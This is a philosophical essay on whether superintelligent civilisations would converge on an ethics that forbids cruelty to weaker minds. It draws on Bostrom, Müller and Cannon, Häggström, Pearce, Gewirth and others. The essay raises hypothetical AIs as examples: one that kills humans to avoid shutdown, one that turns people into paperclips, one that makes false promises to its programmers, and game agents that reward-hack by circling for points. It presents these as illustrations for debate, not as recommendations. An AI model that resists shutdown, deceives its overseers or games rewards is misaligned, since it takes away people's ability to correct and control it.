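# Would a superintelligent civilisation converge on an ethics that forbids cruelty to weaker minds?

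## What the claim says and what it would take to be true

A superintelligence is a mind, or a system of minds, far better than humans at nearly every intellectual task. Some philosophers and futurists expect that any sufficiently intelligent civilisation would arrive at the same ethics, and that this ethics would forbid cruelty to the weak. Others hold that intelligence makes an agent better at getting what it wants but does not determine what it wants or how it treats those who cannot resist.

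The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a version of the question as part of his simulation argument, in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003). The paper considers posthuman civilisations, which have reached most of the technology that physical law allows and whose members may descend from biological beings or from machines. Such a civilisation could run ancestor-simulations, which are computer simulations of its own past detailed enough that the people in them are conscious. Bostrom asked what might lead virtually all posthuman civilisations not to run such simulations. He speculated that they might all come to recognise an ethical prohibition because of the suffering of the simulated people. But he thought it unclear that creating a human race is immoral, since people tend to regard the existence of humanity as a great good. He also noted that, even if a civilisation's members condemned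 the simulations, it would need a social structure able to ban them.

Bostrom was asking about one practice, but the general claim is that superintelligent civilisations, whatever their starting points, would come to share moral views that forbid cruelty to weaker minds, and would live by those views. A weaker mind here is a being that can suffer and cannot effectively resist or retaliate against those who control its fate. "Weaker" refers to power rather than intelligence, so a brilliant prisoner counts as a weaker mind.

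### Two senses of cruelty

In the narrow sense, cruelty means making a being suffer for the sake of the suffering, or without caring about it. The political theorist Judith Shklar gave a similar definition in *Putting Cruelty First* (1982). She defined cruelty as deliberately causing physical pain to "a weaker being" in order to cause it anguish and fear, so her definition includes an imbalance of power. *Cruelty, Sadism, and the Joy of Inflicting Pain for Its Own Sake* (2022) treats cruelty as belonging primarily to agents rather than to their actions. On this account, people can be cruel without understanding their victims' moral standing, and calling them cruel does not depend on judging the act wrong.

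A ban on cruelty of this kind would still permit a great deal of harm. According to the course notes *Tom Regan, Case for Animal Rights* (2005), the philosopher Tom Regan rejected the view that people treat animals acceptably so long as they are kind and not cruel, because someone can act wrongly without being cruel. An essay on The Animals Voice website applies the point to an animal experimenter, who may take no pleasure in the pain he causes and still do wrong by causing unnecessary pain.

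That is why we need the broad sense, in which cruelty is any serious suffering imposed without adequate justification. The difference matters in Bostrom's case. Posthumans who simulate the fourteenth century, including the plague, might regret every death, and a ban on narrow cruelty would not apply to them. A broad ban might, but nearly everyone can accept it without agreeing on which justifications are adequate. A civilisation that thought historical curiosity was an adequate justification could sincerely forbid broad cruelty and still simulate the plague a million times. The broad claim would protect weaker minds only if civilisations also converged on what justifies suffering.

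### Six conditions

For the claim to be true of a civilisation, six things must hold:

1. The civilisation discovers the answers to moral questions.
2. Its members agree on those answers.
3. The answers forbid cruelty.
4. The prohibition covers weaker minds.
5. The members feel moved to obey it.
6. The civilisation stops those who disobey.

Moral realists and antirealists disagree about whether there is anything to discover. Realists take moral claims at face value. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), the claim that Nigel ought to keep his promise purports to report a fact, just as the claim that Nyx is a black cat does, and it is true if things are that way. Realism in the full sense adds that such facts hold independently of what anyone thinks or wants. Antirealists deny that any moral truths are independent in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia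 of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates one version of antirealism with a diamond, which would still consist of carbon if everybody believed otherwise but is worth $1,000 only because people think so. On this version, moral truths depend on what people think, as the diamond's price does. Other antirealists think that moral judgements merely express attitudes, or that they aim at truth but are never true because the world contains no moral facts.

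Even if moral realism is true, a civilisation could fail to find the moral truth, because everybody can be wrong about facts that don't depend on opinion. It also might not look very hard. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine people who have superintelligent advisers but will listen only to conclusions that fit a favoured starting belief, such as an overwhelming concern for biological humans. Politicians already choose advisers this way. Such a civilisation could have every tool it needs to discover that digital minds matter and never ask whether they do.

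Agreement is a separate requirement. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term WAM-convergence for moral convergence that is widespread, accurate and motivating, and they doubt that it would happen even under reasonably good conditions. They point out that two people might both become classical utilitarians, who want as much pleasure and as little suffering as possible, and still disagree about which experiences are best or which physical structures produce them most efficiently. But MacAskill and Moorhouse are considering agreement close enough to bring about a nearly ideal future, and a ban on cruelty needs much less. The two utilitarians could disagree about which pleasures to produce and still both refuse to torture anyone. Agreement on a ban could break down over what justifies causing suffering, if one faction thought that knowledge of the past warranted re-creating a famine and another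 did not.

Even if everyone agreed on the correct ethics, it might still permit what a human observer would call cruel. In Bostrom's first doubt, for example, it may be permissible to simulate a human history with its suffering left in if that history is on balance a great good. It also matters how an ethics ranks cruelty among the vices. Shklar recalled a gentle and principled Catholic friend who asked her why liberals must "bring everything down to cruelty". He abhorred cruelty as a dreadful vice, but for a believer the worst sin is pride, the rejection of God. Shklar's point was that people who broadly agree about right and wrong differ enormously in how they rank the vices, and only those who put cruelty first have no worse vice whose avoidance could excuse it.

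A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* gives the example of an animal, which has moral status if there is some reason to avoid its suffering for the animal's own sake, regardless of the consequences for others. Kant thought that people should avoid cruelty to animals because the habit might lead them to mistreat humans. That reason protects animals only as long as cruelty to them has this effect, and a posthuman able to edit its own psychology could remove the effect.

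Shklar found the classic failure of coverage in Montesquieu's account of the Spanish conquest of the Americas. The conquerors professed a religion of charity but denied that their victims were human, because admitting their victims' humanity would have raised the suspicion that the conquerors themselves were not Christians. A superintelligence might reach a similar exclusion without self-deception. *What might superintelligences value?*, published by Oxford University Press, raises the worry that minds designed to be friendly to humans could one day conclude that humans do not matter, and reluctantly set them aside for some higher purpose. Post-persons, hypothetical beings with a higher moral status than ordinary people, could cite that status to justify doing so.

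The members must also care about doing what they judge to be right. Motivational internalism, as Bromwich (2013) defines it, is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. Externalists reply that a person can sincerely make the judgement and remain unmoved. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an everyday example for each side. Internalists can say that people dislike lectures on their duty to give to charity because they would rather not acquire a belief that would move them to give. Externalists can point to people who accept the duty and still don't give. Internalism is therefore not a secure guarantee of motivation, and even if it is true, the motivation may be weak. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), contemporary philosophers uniformly reject the idea, which J. L. Mackie found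 in Plato, that anyone who grasps the good will pursue it against every contrary inclination.

Shklar's essay gives the example of Uzbek, the tyrant in Montesquieu's *Persian Letters*, who is a model of enlightened rationality and as cruel as any other despot. But Uzbek also wrongly believes that the women he torments in his seraglio love him, and he might have behaved better if he had known the truth. Montesquieu himself believed that "knowledge makes men gentle". A clearer example of failed motivation is the amoralist that philosophers discuss, a rational and strong-willed person who knows what is right and is indifferent to it.

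Enforcement would matter even if almost everyone in the civilisation behaved well, because advanced technology would let a single offender harm a huge number of minds. Bostrom roughly estimates that one computer with the mass of a planet could simulate the entire mental history of humankind using less than a millionth of its processing power for one second. If one member in a billion owned such a machine and nobody could stop them, the other members' ethics would do little to protect the minds simulated on it.

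### How the conditions combine

A claim that depends on six conditions can seem more likely than it is, because all six must hold. For illustration, if each condition had an 80% chance of holding and the six were independent, the chance of all six holding would be 0.8^6, or about 26%. For the whole claim to be 80% likely, each condition would have to be about 96% likely.

The conditions are not independent, however. If each has an 80% chance of being true, the chance of all six together could be as high as 80%, if they all hold or fail together, or as low as zero, if at least one fails in every case. Some clearly make others more likely. People who have discovered the same truth will tend to agree on it, and a society whose members agree and care will have few violators to stop. In a world under one ruler, agreement among the powerful is automatic and enforcement is easy, so the outcome depends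 almost entirely on what the ruler discovers and whether it motivates them.

For other conditions, what makes one more likely can make another less likely. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if realism is true, people are more likely to end up with the same moral beliefs but less likely to act on them, because the truth may be far from what they wanted and may seem alien to them. If antirealism is true and morality depends on a person's own preferences, people are more likely to want to do what they think is right, but less likely to agree with each other. Suppose, again with invented figures, that realism and antirealism are equally likely, that under realism agreement has a 90% chance and motivation 40%, and that under antirealism agreement has a 30% chance and motivation 90%. Agreement then averages 60% and motivation 65%. Multiplying those averages gives 39%, which overstates the chance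 of getting both. That chance is 36% under realism and 27% under antirealism, an average of 31.5%.

Weaker minds could fare well among beings who share no ethics, so giving the claim a low probability does not mean predicting cruelty. Bostrom suggested that posthumans might lose the desire to run ancestor-simulations, because the scientific value could be negligible to them and they could get pleasure more efficiently by stimulating the brain's reward centres directly. They might also hold back out of fear, since a civilisation that cannot rule out being simulated has to consider that its simulators may reward or punish its behaviour. Moral trade, in which parties with different values each get more of what they think good, could also protect weaker minds. The Forethought essay points out that someone can buy a caged bird and set it free, even if the seller doesn't care about birds. Since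 gentle behaviour could have any of these causes, it would be weak evidence that a civilisation's members had converged on an ethics.

### Three strengths of the claim

In its strongest form, the claim covers every possible superintelligence, so a single counterexample would refute it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, offered several candidates, including an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay. They illustrate his orthogonality thesis, that an agent of almost any intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. According to the Oxford University Press essay, Kantians would answer that the desires of rational beings ultimately converge. But according to the same essay, a machine could be superbly efficient at manipulating its surroundings without being rational in the Kantians' richer sense, and their argument would not apply to such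 a machine.

The sand-counter is no objection to a more moderate claim about most of the superintelligences that would actually arise. Bostrom's thesis is about what is logically possible, and he notes that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal could still be hard in practice. *General purpose intelligence*, which defends a slightly narrower version of the thesis, therefore argues separately that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, and that humans who could build human-level AI could build it with any goal. Even if both arguments succeed, they leave open which goals anyone would choose to build, and a mind's origins matter a lot here. Bostrom thought an evolved social species might well have in-group loyalty, resentment of free-riders and perhaps a concern for reputation, while an artificial mind need have none of these. These traits have mixed value for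 weaker minds, who are rarely in the group and whose opinion of the strong seldom has consequences for the strong.

The most modest claim concerns only the descendants of humans, under good conditions. MacAskill and Moorhouse take good conditions to mean that no major obstacle, such as an early decision that later generations cannot undo, stands in the way of an excellent future. These descendants would at least start out similar to one another. A digital mind copied from a human brain might inherit human motives and keep some of them after enhancement, although Bostrom warned that the copying or the enhancement could easily corrupt them. An antirealist can easily accept this version, since it requires only that similar beings end up with similar values. It is much harder to see why aliens, machines and humans would all arrive at one ethics from unrelated beginnings unless there were a moral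 truth, independent of them all, to discover. Evidence from human moral history therefore bears mainly on the modest claim, and supports the bolder ones only to the extent that it shows people discovering a truth that other minds could discover too.

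## Whether knowing that cruelty is wrong would stop a superintelligence

A superintelligence might work out that torturing the minds it simulates is wrong and keep doing it anyway. Whether this could happen depends on how reason relates to desire, and philosophers still disagree about that in roughly the way David Hume and Immanuel Kant did in the eighteenth century.

Hume thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Someone who believes a dog is in pain will help it only if they also want the pain to end, or want something else that helping would bring, such as the owner's gratitude. On this view, a more intelligent agent has truer beliefs and makes better plans, but its basic desires could be anything. Müller and Cannon (2021) write in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that Kant held that more rational beings have both better insight into what is moral and better motivation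 to do it. If Kant was right, a torturer who became rational enough would stop.

### What the orthogonality thesis claims

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit on its final goals, meaning the things it wants for their own sake. This sounds like Hume's view that beliefs alone don't motivate, applied to machines. Bostrom draws support from Hume, but he thinks his thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some moral beliefs do motivate by themselves. An agent with such beliefs might have another desire strong enough to override them, or an agent might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring them. Bostrom also allows for a system that pursues its goal very efficiently even though nothing in it clearly corresponds to a human belief or desire.

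The thesis is hard to refute because Bostrom defines intelligence as, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way unless they will fall on a Tuesday. This man would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than a twinge next Wednesday. Parfit thought the preference irrational. Bostrom can accept that, because the man could still be a brilliant planner who, for example, schedules painful operations for Tuesdays. Bostrom treats morality in the same way. Perhaps there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, but an agent might plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty full understanding requires.

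He allows for some exceptions. A very simple mind may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Neither exception rules out a highly intelligent mind that wants others to suffer.

But Bostrom's critics begin by pointing out that a superintelligence is far better than humans at nearly every intellectual task, not just at planning, and that moral reasoning looks like an intellectual task.

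### Intelligence that can question its own goals

Müller and Cannon argue that people who fear superintelligent AI rely on two different notions of intelligence. These people expect the AI to escape human control because it has general intelligence, the kind humans have but more of it. But the claim that it could have any goal is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to reach a goal that somebody else has set. A generally intelligent being can reflect on the purpose of its task. An adult playing chess with a young child may realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, and let the child win.

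Müller and Cannon imagine a massively improved version of AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go. In the frightening stories about such machines, it can work out that it will lose if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning. But it apparently can't work out that stabbing a human hurts them and is therefore something to avoid, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think this limit on its thinking is arbitrary, because they see no reason why a machine that can recognise that its power switch is relevant couldn't recognise that suffering is too.

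Dung (2024) argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that the orthogonality thesis does not rule out a superintelligence that is good at moral reasoning. The thesis separates intelligence from final goals, and moral reasoning is an ability, not a goal. A superintelligence could give the best answers to moral questions and write the best ethics papers, yet have no desire to do what the papers recommend.

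The mathematician Häggström (2021) makes a similar point about the Go machine in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. He agrees that a superintelligence could consider any thought that a human can, but it might not accept that thought. Humans can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and more intelligence makes them less likely to believe it. Suppose the machine asks itself whether killing everyone would be bad. The answer may well be no if "bad" means "likely to lose me games of Go". If "bad" means "likely to reduce the world's pleasure or add to its suffering", the machine can answer yes and kill everyone anyway, since it only cares about Go.

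Müller and Cannon see no reason why a superintelligence would not reflect on its goals, revise them and act on the revised ones, as humans sometimes do. Häggström replies that an agent needs some standard by which to compare its present goal with the alternative. If a machine whose only final goal is to make paperclips wonders whether to preserve ecosystems instead, its only standard is the number of paperclips, and by that standard switching is almost always a mistake. Similarly, a posthuman historian who cared only about accuracy would judge a rule against simulating plagues by whether it made the simulations more accurate.

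This does not explain why humans are different. Dung suggests two explanations. The more plausible is that humans and AI systems may simply work differently. The other is that the true final goals of humans may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise. But hunger strikers refuse food for a cause, and some die. Häggström thinks people are flexible about their goals partly because they don't know what their goals are, and so try one after another until something fits. He compares the machine to a heroin addict who robs his poor old mother to pay for the next shot. Such an addict can know that robbing her is wrong.

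Superintelligences may not all have fixed goals, however. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the paperclip machine couldn't rise above its narrow view and adopt a worthier goal. Häggström replied that a machine that did this would never have had paperclips as its final goal. He later admitted that this reply is somewhat circular, since it assumes that such stable final goals are possible. A mind with several vague and conflicting goals, as most people have, has no single standard to defend. It could come to give more weight to concern for suffering, but only if it already had some.

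Even an agent with one clear goal might change it under pressure. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, imagine a paperclip machine whose programmers are likely to turn it off. They wouldn't trust a promise to look after them, because they would expect the machine to break it once it was safe. So the machine rewrites its goals to give their wishes equal weight with paperclips, expecting to make more paperclips that way than if it were turned off. When it later becomes strong enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to. It changed because its programmers had power over it while it was weak and because others could see at least part of its goals. Miller and his co-authors expect an agent that quickly becomes by far the strongest in its environment to keep its original goals. Weaker minds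 have no such power over those who control them, so they could not force the same change.

### From moral truth to moral motivation

Müller and Cannon anticipated the reply that a superintelligence might know what is right and not care. They ask whether moral insight without moral motivation is even possible, and say that anyone who assumes it needs to argue for it. Philosophers who deny that it is possible can give an argument that a superintelligence must be moral. Häggström discusses the argument and doubts it. In Dung's version, it runs roughly as follows:

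1. There are objective moral truths.
2. These truths are knowable.
3. So a superintelligence would know what it morally ought to do.
4. Anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something has some motivation to do it.
5. So a superintelligence would have some motivation to do what it morally ought to do.

The first premise is moral realism and the fourth is a strong form of motivational internalism. Häggström needs more than this, because the agent must act on what it knows, not just feel some pull towards it. He calls the full set of assumptions the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

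Many specialists accept moral realism, internalism about moral motivation, or both. Dung reports that in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the largest survey of professional philosophers, 65.35% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 25.88% towards antirealism. On motivation, 41.18% favoured internalism and 44.80% externalism. On the survey's own page, which covers philosophers of every specialism, 41.01% of 1,429 respondents favoured internalism and 39.33% externalism. Internalism seems to have become less popular since the 2009 survey. In the page's comparison of the two surveys, which also counts people who skipped the question or didn't know the issue, internalism fell from 34.91% to 29.63%, while externalism rose from 29.75% to 33.18%.

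The argument needs both realism and internalism, and far fewer metaethicists may accept both than accept either one. The overlap could be anywhere from about 7% to 41%. If the two views were unrelated, it would be 0.6535 × 0.4118, or about 27%. The overlap is probably lower, because Dung thinks realists are clearly more likely than other philosophers to be externalists. Many who call themselves internalists accept only a weaker view, for example that a moral judgement motivates people if they are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might not be psychologically normal.

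Dung thinks the argument fails even if strong internalism is true. He bases this on how internalists explain amoralists, such as a professor of moral philosophy who gives excellent advice but feels no inclination to follow it. Strong internalists usually allow that such a professor could exist, but deny that the professor is sincerely making moral judgements. R. M. Hare, for instance, thought that amoralists use "ought" in an inverted-commas sense, while other internalists think they lack real competence with moral words.

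A superintelligence might announce that killing is wrong and then, without hesitation, turn everyone into paperclips. An internalist can insist that it never really judged killing to be wrong. As Dung remarks, this is not comforting. The internalist's claim is about how to describe the machine's state of mind, and it gives us no reason to expect the machine to behave well.

I think this shows that the argument goes wrong in its third step, with the word "know". If knowing what one ought to do means being able to give the right answers, a superintelligence would presumably know, but internalism doesn't imply that it would care. If knowing requires a sincere judgement in the internalist's sense, anyone who knows will care, but intelligence no longer guarantees such knowledge.

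A Kantian could reply that an amoralist fails to see something real, as a colour-blind person does. An amoralist machine would then have an intellectual defect, and so would not be truly superintelligent. This position is coherent, but it gives no reason to think weaker minds would be safe from a machine with the defect, which could still be far better than humans at physics, engineering and war.

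Even if the argument worked, the moral truths might be bad for weaker minds. Häggström considers the possibility that the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, on which only pleasure and suffering matter. A superintelligence would then have strong moral reasons to turn as much matter as it could into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are not very efficient at producing pleasure, so humans would die. In his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested a compromise for that case, in which the Milky Way is kept for humans and other animals and the rest of the accessible universe is used to produce pleasure.

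### Feeling the victim's pain

In *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, the philosopher Pearce tries to connect intelligence with kindness in a way that doesn't depend on moral judgements. People with mirror-touch synaesthesia feel a touch on their own bodies when they see someone touch another person. Pearce imagines a "full-spectrum superintelligence" with a vastly extended form of this condition. It would understand everyone's thoughts and feelings better than they do themselves.

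Sociopaths are an obvious problem for Pearce, because some of them score high on IQ tests and know that their victims suffer. He answers that their knowledge is incomplete. In his view, another creature's pain is an objective feature of the world, and anyone who can't grasp it from that creature's point of view has missed something. Ordinary people miss a lot of it too. He thinks that someone who felt every victim's pain as their own could not wantonly hurt others.

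Dung's replies don't answer this. He says an ability is not a motive, but the knowledge Pearce describes comes with a motive. People don't need a moral theory to pull their hand off a hot stove. If knowing that a victim is being burned means feeling the burn, a torturer has the same motive to stop. This motive doesn't involve a moral judgement, so it doesn't matter what internalists count as one.

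But a superintelligence needn't be like this. Pearce accepts that a machine with no feelings could fill the world with bliss or misery and have no idea what it was doing. In a comment under the essay, G Gordon Worley III objects that humans empathise by using the same machinery to model themselves and other people, and that a superintelligence may not work that way. Someone replying to him concedes that an unfeeling AI could take over the world. Such an AI could still harm people even though it would lack full-spectrum intelligence.

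A superintelligence that did feel everyone's pain would have a strong reason to stop feeling it. It could end the pain, or it could switch off its own empathy, which might be much easier. It would then no longer be full-spectrum, but it would still be in charge. A mind also may not need to be feeling a pain to know exactly what it is like. Someone who has passed a kidney stone may remember for years what it was like without still being in pain.

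A sadist who felt the victim's pain in full might still inflict it. A penitent who whips himself feels the pain as his own and continues, so feeling a pain as one's own doesn't make it impossible to inflict. A vengeful superintelligence might accept a share of its enemy's agony to get revenge. Pearce could object that a sadist who enjoyed the shared pain would not be sharing it accurately, since the victim doesn't enjoy it. But I see no contradiction in a sadist feeling the agony just as the victim does and also feeling a greater delight at having caused it.

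Pearce allows that today's mirror-touch synaesthetes could be evil in one sense, because their cognitive limits stop them from acting rationally for the well-being of all. A full-spectrum superintelligence would not have these limits. This argument assumes that it is irrational to prefer one's own delight or revenge to the well-being of all, which Hume would have denied. The reply to Worley supports this assumption with a claim about personal identity, that a full-spectrum mind would recognise that the ordinary view of the self is false and so, if rational, would aim at everyone's well-being. That may be right, but it is controversial metaphysics and does not follow from feeling other people's pain.

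Pearce's argument works much better against callousness than against harm that a superintelligence thinks is justified. A being that feels every burn can't be indifferent to burns, and indifference is enough for cruelty in the narrow sense. But a mind that felt the terror of one gladiator would also feel the excitement of fifty thousand spectators, and if it simply added up these feelings, it might let the games go on.

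### Whether abilities and values grow together

Peter Railton makes a more modest claim than Pearce, in a 2020 chapter that Dung quotes. He suggests that learning moral values and learning to respond properly to the rest of the world depend on each other, and he cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If so, sensitivity to what matters ethically could be a deep feature of highly intelligent machines, hard to remove without damaging their other abilities. Railton claims only that a superintelligence would by default develop moral abilities along with its others, not that it must be moral.

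Dung gives Railton the same answer as Müller and Cannon, that moral ability is not moral motivation. I think this is too quick, because it depends on what Railton means by sensitivity. A con artist is very sensitive to loneliness and trust, and uses them to choose victims. If Railton means only this kind of sensitivity, Dung is right. But if he means that an agent can't fully learn about the world without coming to care about others, he is claiming that some abilities require particular goals, which is what Dung says a critic of orthogonality has to show. Evidence could then settle the matter, though the evidence from psychopaths is mixed. Their deficits suggest that learning about the world is connected to learning to care about others, but many of them can still plan well enough to hurt people.

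Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues on evolutionary grounds that knowledge and values are connected. He says animals evolved the two together, rather than starting with a neutral picture of the world and adding preferences later. An animal that spits out a bitter berry is both judging it to be bad and predicting that it is poisonous. Its eyes pick out dangers and opportunities and largely ignore everything else. Heylighen thinks any intelligence in the real world needs values in this way, because without them it would have far too much to consider. Even chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, has roughly 30^60, or 4 × 10^88, sequences of moves, which he says is more than the number of particles in the universe. He thinks a machine that judged every possibility only by its effect on the number of paperclips would never finish thinking.

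Heylighen gives a good argument that an intelligent agent needs some way of telling what is relevant, but it doesn't show that the agent must be kind. A cat's perception is full of values, but none of them lead it to spare the mouse. Chess programs beat the best humans without examining every sequence of moves by learning which positions are good for winning. Heylighen can fairly reply that chess is a small, closed world and that an agent in the open world would need much richer values. But a torturer also needs rich knowledge of what is relevant, such as which threats will frighten a prisoner.

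His argument about large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, is stronger. They learn from billions of texts written by people, and he argues that they absorb the writers' values along with their knowledge. A model asked to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly choose a word like "wrong". In his view, a model that learned from human texts how to design paperclip factories would never suggest using human flesh as a raw material. But a model that takes its values from people may also take their blind spots. Human writers overwhelmingly condemn murder, but they have condemned cruelty to slaves and farm animals much less consistently. A model may also learn what people approve of without acting on it, so its behaviour has to be tested.

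### From what is possible to what is likely

The orthogonality thesis still holds as a claim about what could exist, despite these critics' objections, so knowing that cruelty is wrong would not stop every possible superintelligence. But we can infer very little from the thesis about how common cruel superintelligences would be. Something can be possible but too unlikely to plan for, such as a fair coin landing heads a hundred times in a row.

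Miller and colleagues draw a related distinction between weak and strong versions of the orthogonality thesis. The weak thesis is that, for more or less any combination of intelligence and final goal, an agent could have both in at least one environment. The strong thesis is that it could have both in any environment. Their story about the programmers counts only against the strong thesis. If superintelligences usually have to win the trust of powerful neighbours, certain goals will be rare among them, although a solitary superintelligence could have any of those goals.

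How often a cruel superintelligence would arise depends largely on how superintelligences come into being. In 2012 Bostrom thought it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than one with human-like values. Dung argues that reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system by rewarding it, gives some support to the orthogonality thesis, but he says this doesn't tell us how hard it would be to give an advanced AI good goals on purpose. Developers can choose almost any reward, although a system learns little from rewards that come too rarely. Some systems that play video games have learned to collect points by going round in circles forever. But Dung leaves open whether almost any reward could produce the wide range of real-world abilities that a superintelligence would have. The systems with the widest abilities today began by learning from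 human texts, and if Heylighen is right about them, human-like values may be easier to produce than Bostrom expected.

There are also possibilities between one morality for everyone and any goal at all. Häggström credits the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong with picturing an agent's goal as a point that moves whenever the agent revises it. If orthogonality holds in full, the point could come to rest almost anywhere. If the argument from moral realism is sound, it could come to rest only at the goal that the true morality prescribes. There might instead be a handful of resting places, some kind and some cruel, and the agent's starting point would determine which it reached. Two equally intelligent civilisations could then end up treating weaker minds very differently because one began with a little sympathy and the other with none.

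## Whether reflection from different starting points would reach the same ethics

Parfit, who thought the man indifferent to Tuesdays irrational, expected starting points to matter much less. In *On What Matters* (2011) he claimed that people would come to hold similar beliefs about what matters if they all knew the relevant facts, used the same concepts, thought carefully about the arguments and escaped distorting influences. The claim mattered to him because he believed that there are moral truths and that people can recognise them by thinking. If careful thinkers in ideal conditions still disagreed deeply, he would have had little reason to trust his own judgement over theirs. This is why Nietzsche, who sometimes seemed to deny that suffering is bad in itself, worried him. Parfit spent a chapter arguing that their disagreement was shallower than it looked.

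In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that people have reason to do what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational, meaning that they had all the relevant true beliefs, had no false ones and had made their desires coherent. He took the idea of a reason to imply that all fully rational people would want the same things done in the same circumstances, and he held that if they would not, there are no moral facts. According to Hassan (2019), in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, Smith was confident that they would agree partly because moral debate has tended to bring people's views together. Hassan objects that something other than reasoning may have caused this convergence.

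Hassan calls a moral disagreement fundamental if it would persist between people who were rational, open to new evidence and fully informed about everything except morality. Many disputes are not fundamental. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. A superintelligent civilisation could settle most disputes of that kind. It could also run billions of simulated processes for each person, each working out what that person would think after millions of years of reflection, but fundamental disagreements might remain.

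*Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* points out that whether people would converge on the same ethics is a separate question from whether moral realism is true. An antirealist who follows Kant could expect all humans to reach the same ideals after enough reflection, while a realist could expect them to disagree forever, with one side right. A prisoner of a superintelligent civilisation would care much more about whether its members agreed not to torture than about whether their agreement matched an independent truth.

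Still, moral realism is the most obvious reason to expect agreement beyond humans. *Against Coercion* (2026) compares morality with mathematics, where a human, an AI and an extraterrestrial who follow a correct proof all reach the same result. If there are objective moral truths, and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, it would arrive at them whether or not its designers wanted it to. But a proof compels only those who accept its axioms. Mathematicians who accept the axiom of choice can prove that a solid ball can be split into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size, but those who reject the axiom need not believe it. Two minds with flawless logic could likewise disagree about torture if only one started from the premise that suffering is bad.

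*Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) claims, more cautiously, that if the same moral truths apply to everyone, humans and AI systems might converge on some judgements because both can reflect. But the paper limits this claim to the period before AI systems far surpass humans in moral capacities, and a superintelligent civilisation might be well past that point.

### Gewirth's argument from agency

Alan Gewirth tried to show that agreement does not depend on which values an agent starts with. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), he argued that anyone who acts for any purpose at all must grant other agents freedom and well-being, on pain of self-contradiction. By freedom he meant control over one's own behaviour through unforced choice, and by well-being the things an agent needs in order to act, such as life and health. The argument runs roughly as follows:

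1. An agent acts for some purpose.
2. It regards the purpose as good, at least in the sense that it thinks the purpose worth pursuing.
3. It needs freedom and well-being to pursue any purpose successfully.
4. So it must regard its own freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
5. So it must claim a right to them, which means holding that others ought not to interfere with them.
6. Its ground for claiming the right is simply that it is an agent with purposes.
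7. So it must accept that every other agent with purposes has the same right.

If this argument works, it applies even to Bostrom's sand-counting machine, which can't count sand if someone locks it up or takes it apart. It would see that it must leave other agents alone, even if it had no sympathy for them.

Critics have mostly attacked the fifth step. Alasdair MacIntyre objected in *After Virtue* (1981) that needing something is different from having a right to it. Gewirth's defence was that an agent who denies having the right must accept that others may interfere with something it regards as necessary, and that it can't consistently accept this. Bernard Williams replied in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that the agent can decline to lay down any rule about what others may do. A soldier needs to stay alive to do anything, but he might not think enemy soldiers do wrong by shooting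 at him.

The seventh step is also doubtful. Even if the agent does claim a right, it may mean only that its own purposes give it grounds to demand that others leave it alone. Every other agent then has grounds to make the same demand. But a jailer can agree that his prisoner has excellent grounds for demanding release without thinking that they give him a reason to unlock the door. Deryck Beyleveld answered dozens of objections in *The Dialectical Necessity of Morality* (1991), but few philosophers have accepted the argument.

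Gewirth's argument looks weaker still for an agent that nobody can threaten. A superintelligence that humans can't harm would lose nothing by making no claims about what others may do, whereas a human who did the same would give up a useful protest. Gewirth would answer that his argument is about consistency, not fear. That is true, but if Williams is right, an agent can decline to make such claims without contradicting itself.

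Even a sound version of Gewirth's argument would base protection on agency rather than the capacity to suffer. Gewirth allowed that beings with some of an agent's abilities, such as children and animals, have rights in proportion to how close they come to full agency. A digital mind that felt agony but couldn't plan would then have few or no rights, and anyone who wanted to get round the principle could deliberately build such minds. A defender could reply that wanting pain to stop is already a purpose, but Gewirth's argument rests on what agents need in order to act, and this mind can't act.

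### The coherent torturer

Sharon Street thinks that consistency alone cannot commit everyone to morality, contrary to Gewirth. In *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she discusses people with bizarre values who make no mistake of logic or fact. One example, taken from Allan Gibbard, is an ideally coherent version of the emperor Caligula, who wants above all to make others suffer. Street holds that what someone has reason to do depends on what follows from their own values, given the facts. This Caligula values torture and none of his other values count against it, so she accepts that he has reason to torture people.

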